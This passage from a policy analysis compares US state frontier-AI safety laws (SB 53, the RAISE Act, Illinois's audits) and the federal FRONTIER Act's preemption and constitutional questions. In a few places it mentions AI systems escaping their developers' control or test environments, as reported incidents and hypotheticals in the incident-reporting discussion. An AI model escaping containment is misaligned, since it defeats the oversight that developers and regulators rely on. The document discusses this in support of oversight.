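SB 1047 was the most ambitious of the California and New York bills. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that developers would have had to submit safety plans to the attorney general and be able to turn off models they controlled. The attorney general could have held them liable if those models caused harm or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The bill would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that rent out large computing clusters. Experts told CSIS that even strong supporters of AI safety in Europe would have found the bill too burdensome at the time.

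Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected that the bill covered models based on their cost and the computation they used. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a "false sense of security". He asked a group of experts to propose a better approach.

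The experts, Bommasani and colleagues, published their final report in June 2025 and did not endorse any bill. They recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. They also wanted a system for reporting harm after a model's release, and thresholds that officials could change as the technology developed. Because there was little science on AI testing, they drew on simulations and on the history of the internet, consumer products and energy. They favoured policies that would produce evidence for later decisions, which is close to what Brandeis had in mind.

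Senator Scott Wiener already had a smaller bill, SB 53, to protect whistleblowers and plan a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups. Three weeks after the report came out, he added requirements that companies publish safety plans and report serious incidents. In *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he credited the experts' recommendations and said the new requirements would turn companies' voluntary commitments into law.

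SB 53 kept several parts of SB 1047, including safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the threshold of 10^26 operations. It left out the shutdown requirement and the duties on computing companies. It also gave developers 15 days to report most incidents, instead of the 72 hours SB 1047 would have allowed.

SB 53, the law Newsom signed, did little to address the objection in his veto message. It still applies only to the largest models, and its heavier duties apply only to the largest companies. An earlier version would have required the attorney general to alert the legislature if smaller developers began to pose a catastrophic risk, but lawmakers removed that provision. SB 53 differs from SB 1047 mainly in having lighter duties, which suggests that the size threshold had not been the biggest obstacle.

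The original RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025 before California enacted SB 53, drew more on SB 1047. It covered models that cost at least $100 million to train and required incident reports within 72 hours. It also covered some cheaper models made by distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. CSIS thinks lawmakers probably added this provision because DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had released a cheap but capable distilled model in January 2025.

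When New York switched to California's wording, it kept the 72-hour deadline but dropped the distillation rule and the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so nobody will find out how those two rules would have worked.

The Illinois law uses California's definitions and a whistleblower section similar to California's, along with New York's reporting deadline and maximum penalties. It also requires outside audits, which lawmakers in California and New York had considered and dropped. The audit requirement is the clearest case so far of a state testing something the others had not.

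New York and Illinois copied SB 53 before there was much evidence about how it worked. The law had been in force for less than three months when New York adopted its amended text, and for about six when Illinois acted. California's first public summary of incidents is not due until January 2027. The text they copied had survived negotiations with industry and a governor's review, but they also copied its weaknesses, such as the narrow definition of a critical safety incident.

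This looks like the duplication that Cai and Treisman expected, and is almost the reverse of states choosing different rules to discourage copying. California had little reason to discourage copying, since matching laws weaken the complaint that state laws form a patchwork. The prospect of a federal law modelled on the states' approach may also have encouraged them to converge, as Callander and Harstad's model would predict.

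### Colorado's abandoned experiment

In May 2024, Colorado became the first state to require developers and users of AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination in important decisions, such as hiring, lending and housing. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and urged lawmakers to improve it before it was due to take effect in February 2026.

Industry groups continued to oppose the law, and legislators could not agree on how to fix it. In August 2025 they postponed it until 30 June 2026, and in May 2026 they replaced it.

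The original duties therefore never applied to anyone. Nobody learned whether they would have reduced discrimination, or whether the law would have lowered the state's productivity by 1 percent, the forecast on which the US Chamber of Commerce based its national estimate. Other states were reacting to the law before it could produce results. Virginia's legislature passed a similar bill in early 2025, and Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it that March.

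Colorado's experience showed that a broad duty of care is hard to put into practice and hard to defend politically. That is useful to legislators, but they could have learned much more if the law had been in effect for two or three years.

### What passed and what failed

The CSIS comparison covered six state frontier bills, the European code of practice, commitments that AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and a proposal from Anthropic. It followed the state bills through June 2026. The most demanding bills had made little progress, while modest ones that resembled what companies already did had become law. CSIS concluded that the states were serving as laboratories and that Congress should build on their work.

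Passing a law, however, shows what lawmakers will vote for and what companies will tolerate. It gives very little evidence of whether the law prevents harm. CSIS describes the measures that most frameworks share as the minimum that everyone involved could accept, and doubts that they would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

The early success of one modest law, California's SB 53, may also have kept states from trying stronger ones. CSIS suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect," in which New York and Massachusetts quickly moved their own bills in the same direction once California had enacted it.

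Many of the same people worked on these frameworks, so the agreement among them is much weaker evidence that they are right than if they had been written independently. Rishi Bommasani, a lead writer of California's expert report, was also a vice chair of the European working group on transparency. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who had supported SB 1047, chaired the European group on reducing technical risks. The same few developers also lobbied on nearly all of the frameworks.

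Even the political result may not last. Illinois has already passed the kind of audit requirement that failed elsewhere, and California may still bring back the shutdown power.

### No state to compare with

The welfare experiments of the 1990s were a better test. A state's new work requirement applied only to people who claimed welfare in that state. Federal officials often made states assign some families at random to the old rules, so researchers could compare their jobs and incomes with those of families under the new rules.

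A state law on frontier AI also affects other states, because a developer usually trains one model for the whole country and publishes its safety framework online. If California's SB 53 makes that model safer, the model is safer in Texas too. Someone who compared the two states would find no difference and might conclude that the law did nothing, even if it worked.

This also adds to the free-riding problem. In the economists' models, a state that waits benefits only once it adopts a successful policy, but Texas can get much of the protection of California's law without passing anything.

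Researchers could instead compare developers before and after SB 53 took effect, but it would be hard to isolate the law's effect because models became much more capable during 2026 and the federal government changed its approach to them. Comparing companies just above and just below $500 million in revenue would also be difficult, because there are perhaps 15 frontier developers and a start-up differs from a company like OpenAI in many ways besides revenue.

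Varying the rules among developers might work better than varying them among states. A legislature could require audits of a randomly chosen half of developers in the first year and of the rest in the second. With so few developers, the results would be rough, but still more informative than a comparison of California with Texas.

### Measuring rare disasters

Frontier AI laws aim to prevent events that might not happen even without them, so their success is very hard to measure. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1 percent a year without a law and 0.5 percent with a good one. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe for ten years would be about 90 percent without the law and 95 percent with it, so a decade without one would be almost no evidence that the law worked. Even a century without one would still be weak evidence, because the chances would be 37 and 61 percent.

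Officials can learn faster from smaller accidents and near misses, which are more common. Aviation regulators rely heavily on them. But the states' reporting rules leave out many such events, including escapes that injure nobody, so the official record will contain few incidents. The numbers will also be hard to interpret, because a doubling of reports in 2027 could mean that models had become more dangerous or that developers had become more honest.

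Changes in company behaviour are easier to observe. CSIS cites the 2025 AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The index found that only three of seven companies reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks, such as bioterrorism. Repeating that survey would show whether more companies report such tests now that California requires large developers to explain how they assess catastrophic risks. It would not show whether the tests were any good, or whether companies acted on the results.

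### What the states can still learn

States can find out whether a reporting or audit duty is workable. From January 2027, offices in three states will receive much the same incident reports, so differences in handling will mostly reflect the offices themselves. New York's fee-funded office might ask better questions than California's two new employees, or it might only collect more paperwork.

The states' different reporting deadlines are also worth comparing. If the later report to California usually corrects serious mistakes in the earlier one to New York, 72 hours may be too short for a full account. If the two are nearly identical, California could shorten its deadline with little downside. The states would need to share these confidential reports with each other or with researchers to make the comparison.

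Illinois's audits, which start in 2028, could produce the most valuable evidence. If the auditors find broken promises that officials in California and New York missed, lawmakers in those states will have good reason to require audits too. It will be harder to interpret the results if the auditors find almost nothing, because the developers may be keeping their promises or the auditors may not be looking hard enough.

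## Will courts or Congress take the authority back?

The three states can run these comparisons only while their laws stay in force. Federal judges could strike the laws down under the Constitution, or Congress could override them. Striking down SB 53 would remove California's rules without giving any federal agency new power over AI developers. Congress, however, could replace the state laws with federal rules.

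### The dormant Commerce Clause

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. The Supreme Court has long inferred that states may not obstruct that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This principle is called the dormant Commerce Clause. A state law that discriminates against out-of-state businesses almost always fails. A law that treats everyone alike can still fail if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits, under the test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970).

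*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder. California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in pens too small to turn around in. Californians get nearly all their pork from other states, so the ban mostly affected farmers elsewhere. Without claiming discrimination, the producers argued that a state may not pass a law that in practice controls business outside its borders. All nine justices refused to adopt that as a general rule, because many ordinary state laws affect business elsewhere.

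The producers also lost under *Pike*, but only five to four, and the majority disagreed about the reason. Three justices thought judges had no way to weigh farmers' costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Four found that the producers had not shown a large enough burden on interstate commerce. Six justices, including the four dissenters, still accepted the balancing test, so a developer could try using it to challenge a frontier AI law.

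A dormant Commerce Clause challenge to SB 53's safety framework requirement would probably fail. The law applies equally to Californian and out-of-state developers, and many of the companies it covers are Californian. Each developer also decides what to promise in its framework. Even if a framework cost many times the $33,500 a year estimated for the Commerce Department's reporting rule, a judge could strike down the requirement only by finding that cost clearly excessive compared with the benefit of preventing mass deaths.

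A harder question is whether California can require an incident report when a Texas company's agent escapes from a data centre in Texas. Unlike New York's law, California's SB 53 does not require the model to have any link to the state. In *Ross*, the Court left room to challenge a state law that directly regulates outsiders with no connection to the state. A developer with customers or offices in California would have a connection, and a court could avoid the problem by reading SB 53 to require one.

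California's November 2026 proposals would be easier to challenge. If the state ordered a developer to shut down a model, people in other states could lose access too. Two states might also require incompatible safeguards in the same model. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), the Court struck down an Illinois rule that required curved mudguards on trucks, partly because Arkansas required straight ones. A developer could argue that retraining a model for each state is even less practical than changing mudguards at the border.

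### Compelled disclosure

The First Amendment limits the government's power to force companies to speak. Courts accept compelled disclosure most readily in advertising. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require that lawyers' ads promising no fees for clients who lose also say that those clients might owe court costs. A state can usually require companies to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial" information if the requirement is reasonable and not too burdensome. Judges tend to demand a much stronger justification when a disclosure has little to do with a sale or calls for opinions.

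In 2024 the Ninth Circuit, which hears federal appeals from California, ruled against two of the state's disclosure laws. *X Corp. v. Bonta* concerned a law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech, extremism and misinformation. The court found that this probably violated the First Amendment because it made them take positions on controversial subjects. *NetChoice v. Bonta* concerned a law that required online businesses to assess whether their services might expose children to harmful content and plan how to reduce the risk. The court found this requirement probably unconstitutional too, although the assessments would have gone to the state, not the public.

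A developer could use both decisions against SB 53's framework requirement, because a framework is not an advertisement and a company that explains how it judges catastrophic risk has to give opinions as well as facts. However, the two earlier laws were about speech that users might see, and SB 53 is mostly about cyberattacks, weapons and models that escape control. California also has a stronger reason for SB 53, which aims to prevent mass casualties. The developer's argument would be strongest on weapons advice, where the danger comes partly from information a model gives its users.

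Requiring incident reports is much safer for the state. A report is mostly a brief factual account, and governments have long required accident reports from airlines, carmakers and drug companies. Explaining why an event qualifies takes some judgement, but only about that event, and the developer doesn't have to publish the report.

### The lawsuits so far

In January 2026 the Justice Department set up the AI Litigation Task Force that Executive Order 14365 had called for. Its first known target was Colorado. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to block the state's original law on algorithmic discrimination before it took effect, arguing among other things that the law would force the company to change what its chatbot said.

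The Justice Department joined the case later that month and made a different argument. It said the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by pressing companies to avoid unintended racial disparities while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity. Colorado agreed to delay enforcement, and lawmakers replaced the law in May before a judge ruled on the constitutional arguments. The department's theory doesn't apply to SB 53, because that law's duties have nothing to do with race or sex.

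xAI had already sued California in December 2025 over AB 2013, a law that makes developers of generative AI publish summaries of their training data. It argued that the law took its trade secrets without compensation, compelled it to speak and was too vague. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continued, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. That was a preliminary ruling, but by early December there was no public sign that any court had blocked the law. SB 53 would be harder to attack over trade secrets because it lets developers redact them.

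As far as public reports show, neither the task force nor any company had sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 by early December 2026. The New York and Illinois laws had not yet taken effect. A developer that dislikes SB 53 can also wait until the attorney general seeks a penalty, then argue in its defence that the law is unconstitutional. OpenAI's support for matching state rules suggests that some developers prefer the state laws to the alternatives. A company that sued to avoid publishing its safety plans would also attract unwelcome attention.

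### From a moratorium to a federal standard

Congress first considered overriding state AI laws without putting much in their place. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation as part of a large budget bill. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the proposal failed after opposition from state lawmakers, attorneys general, consumer advocates and some Republicans. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium from the bill. An attempt to add similar language to the annual defence bill failed that December.

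Industry groups kept pressing for preemption. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) estimated that it would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity. The estimate also covers state AI laws in general, so it does not measure the cost of frontier laws.

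On 20 March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework would have stopped states from regulating how companies develop AI, but let them keep laws such as those protecting children. The White House also advised Congress not to create a new federal body to write AI rules.

On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, which offered more regulation in exchange for preemption. It would have required frontier developers nationwide to write safety plans, report incidents, undergo outside audits and protect whistleblowers. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Trahan's office, put the proposed budget for CAISI, the federal testing centre, at $100 million a year, compared with $15 million at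 the time.

In return, the draft would have barred states from enforcing laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models. This preemption would have expired after three years, to force Congress to revisit the subject. Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, and listed AB 2013 among the laws it would preempt. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that the wording could preempt the three frontier laws as well. Both descriptions can be true, because Congress can copy a state's rules into federal law and stop the state from enforcing its own version.

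The draft drew wide-ranging objections. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) called it the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported opposition from industry, civil society and labour groups. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House was sceptical of any strict requirements on companies. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged the draft's safety rules the best federal proposal so far, but thought that, as written, the draft would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption.

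### What the FRONTIER Act would displace

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July 2026 with two more Republicans and two more Democrats. The House referred it to two committees the same day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Public Knowledge now backs the bill because the sponsors limited preemption to catastrophic risk, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. AB 2013 would probably survive, since the training-data summaries it requires are not about catastrophic risk. But the bill no longer limits preemption to three years.

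Section 9(b) of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, or incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, so these are almost certainly the laws the sponsors are targeting.

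| State duty | Which states | Likely effect of section 9(b) | Federal duty in the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published safety framework | All three | Falls | Similar, but must meet federal minimum requirements |
| Transparency report for each new model | All three | Falls where it concerns catastrophic risk | Similar report |
| Incident reports | All three | Fall | Within 72 hours to the Commerce Department; within 24 hours to law enforcement if life is in imminent danger |
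| Confidential summaries of internal risks | All three | Fall | Normally every three months, to the Commerce Department |
| Yearly outside audit | Illinois | Falls | Yearly audit, plus continuing assessment of the very largest developers |
| Registration and fees | New York, Illinois | Probably fall | Yearly registration and fees |
| Whistleblower protection | California, Illinois | Probably survives | None |
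| Ban on false statements about catastrophic risk | All three | Unclear | Ban on knowingly false statements in transparency reports |

The whistleblower sections would probably survive because they protect employees and do not fit any of the three areas. The June draft had a federal whistleblower section, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, but the July bill has none. New York would have the least left, because without registration, incident reports or fees, DIGIT would have almost nothing to administer.

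The bill's savings clauses, which list what states may still do, would let states enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, such as bans on consumer fraud. States could also regulate the businesses and people who use AI, protect children, and set rules for their own governments' purchases of AI. The clauses would not preserve a state duty to publish a safety framework, because that duty falls on developers and concerns catastrophic risk.

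Section 9(b) covers disclosures, audits and incident reports. It does not clearly cover some of the strongest measures California is considering, such as an order to shut down a model or a cap on recursive self-improvement. A developer could still argue that a shutdown order conflicts with the bill's emergency powers, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model. A court might agree, but it would have to infer that preemption. As written, the bill would expressly preempt California's mild disclosure rules but leave the state's power to stop a model in dispute.

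States would keep a role in enforcement. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and sue developers that break the federal rules. But if the US attorney general sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to wait.

The federal duties would be stricter in several ways than the ones they replaced. The bill's definition of a critical safety incident includes loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so it would probably have covered the hack of Hugging Face, which SB 53 did not. Erin Houchin, a Republican sponsor, mentioned an AI system that had escaped its developer's test environment that same week, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026).

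The federal penalties would also be larger. A developer could owe up to $1 million for each day of a violation, so one that published its framework 30 days late could owe up to $30 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million in total. The federal penalties would apply to every frontier developer, including start-ups that the state penalties don't cover.

The bill's size test would also cover more start-ups. It defines a large frontier developer as one that, over three years, took in more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A heavily funded company could meet that test long before its revenue reached the states' threshold of $500 million a year. But a big company that trained a frontier model on a smaller budget might count as large in California and not under the federal bill.

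Section 9 would require states to stop enforcing their laws upon enactment, but developers would have a year to publish a framework and hire an auditor, and the Commerce Department would have 180 days to set up its system for incident reports. For up to a year, no government could require a safety framework. Congress could fix this gap by delaying preemption until the federal duties begin.

The word "new" in section 9(b) would probably cause litigation too. It could mean state duties adopted after the federal act, in which case SB 53 would survive, or duties that go beyond the federal ones, which might let a state enforce an identical rule. The sponsors' summary supports neither reading, because it identifies the existing laws as the target. But many judges give little weight to such summaries when the statute's text suggests a different meaning.

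### Who decides which rule is stricter?

Trahan has since changed her position on preemption. On 19 November 2026 she released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act with floor preemption, which would let stricter state laws stand. Targeted News Service carried her announcement that the full text would follow, but Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that it had not appeared. The SAFE AI Act, which exists only as an outline, would also let states keep stricter rules. It is unclear whether Obernolte and the other Republican sponsors accept Trahan's revision.

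Floor preemption might preserve less of current state law than it seems to. If the revised bill keeps the duties in the July version, most existing state duties would be no stricter than the federal ones. California allows 15 days to report an incident, while the federal deadline would be 72 hours, and Illinois's audit closely resembles the federal audit. State whistleblower protections would survive, as would any stricter standards that California or New York adopted later. The change would therefore matter most for future state laws.

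Even with the text, it would often be hard to tell which rule is more protective. Suppose federal law required a report within 72 hours of any loss of control, and a state required one within 24 hours but only if someone was hurt. A judge who compared only the deadlines would keep the state rule, but one who compared the whole reporting systems might not, because the state rule would cover fewer incidents.

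Congress can let an agency decide whether a state rule can stand, as it has done elsewhere. California needs an EPA waiver to set its own vehicle emission standards, and the Clean Air Act requires the agency to consider whether those standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. Under the hazardous materials transportation law, a company or a state can ask the Transportation Department to decide whether federal law preempts a state rule.

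The July version of the FRONTIER Act gives no official the job of deciding which rules a developer must follow. If the revised bill doesn't either, a developer would have to sue a state, or defend itself against one, to find out. The Commerce Department could offer its opinion, but after *Loper Bright* a court would not have to accept it. Federal courts might disagree until the Supreme Court settled the question.

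CCIA and other supporters of a single standard can fairly object that a federal floor would let the patchwork of state laws grow. Duplicate paperwork should be less of a problem, because all three states could probably accept compliance with the FRONTIER Act in place of some of their own duties, even with Illinois's condition on audits. A developer would face substantial extra work only where a state had deliberately gone further than Congress.

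### The next Congress

The FRONTIER Act will expire when the new Congress begins in January 2027, so its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then have a House majority, which makes the House more likely to pass a federal floor than a law that only removes state rules. On 1 December, Trahan argued that voters had backed AI guardrails in the midterm elections and that Democrats should not wait until 2028 to deliver them, according to Targeted News Service.

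Most bills that pass the House still need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. The White House has asked for a light national standard that displaces state laws, while Trahan now wants a stronger one that adds to them. A compromise could revive the three-year limit on preemption, or let states go further only on some subjects.

If the two sides can't agree, the state laws will stay in force and probably spread. Industry has had trouble stopping them one at a time. In May 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast, CCIA asked Connecticut Governor Ned Lamont to veto a broad AI bill because it could fragment regulation, but he signed it.

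### Writing a statute after *Loper Bright*

Courts would apply the same doctrines to a new federal law that they have used to limit older ones, so Congress would have to say expressly which decisions it was leaving to an agency.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act does this fairly well. It creates an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who must set minimum requirements for safety frameworks within 180 days and then update them as "necessary or appropriate". Courts should read that phrase as a grant of discretion. The Under Secretary must also write criteria for when a model change is substantial enough to require a new transparency report.

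The bill also provides for licensed outside assessors. Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one. The assessor would judge whether the company's safeguards are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This assessment goes well beyond Illinois's audit. The Under Secretary would set the rules for licensing, conflicts of interest and the minimum content of assessments.

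The power to suspend a model is the one most likely to raise a major question, but section 8 of the bill grants it explicitly. The Commerce Secretary could restrict or suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An initial order would last at most 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding. Courts would still decide for themselves what counts as "imminent", because the bill defines an imminent risk only as a "present or impending" one and gives no one authority to refine that definition.

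Section 8 would also take some power away from the executive branch. It would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk, so a future administration could not use the Defense Production Act for that purpose.

*Jarkesy* should cause the bill little trouble because the Commerce Department could not impose fines itself. The US attorney general or a participating state attorney general would have to seek them in court. A developer that broke an emergency order could owe up to $10 million a day, but it could ask for a jury before it had to pay.

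The bill delegates less authority where technology is likely to change fastest. The Under Secretary could raise the threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. If developers learned to build equally dangerous models with a tenth of the computation, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them. The Under Secretary could ask for more information in incident reports but could not change the definition of a critical safety incident. The June draft would have delegated more by letting the Commerce Secretary update key definitions.

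The White House's advice against a new rulemaking body is hard to reconcile with this. If Congress followed that advice and did not let an existing agency write the rules either, judges would have to settle the meaning of every unclear term in the law case by case.
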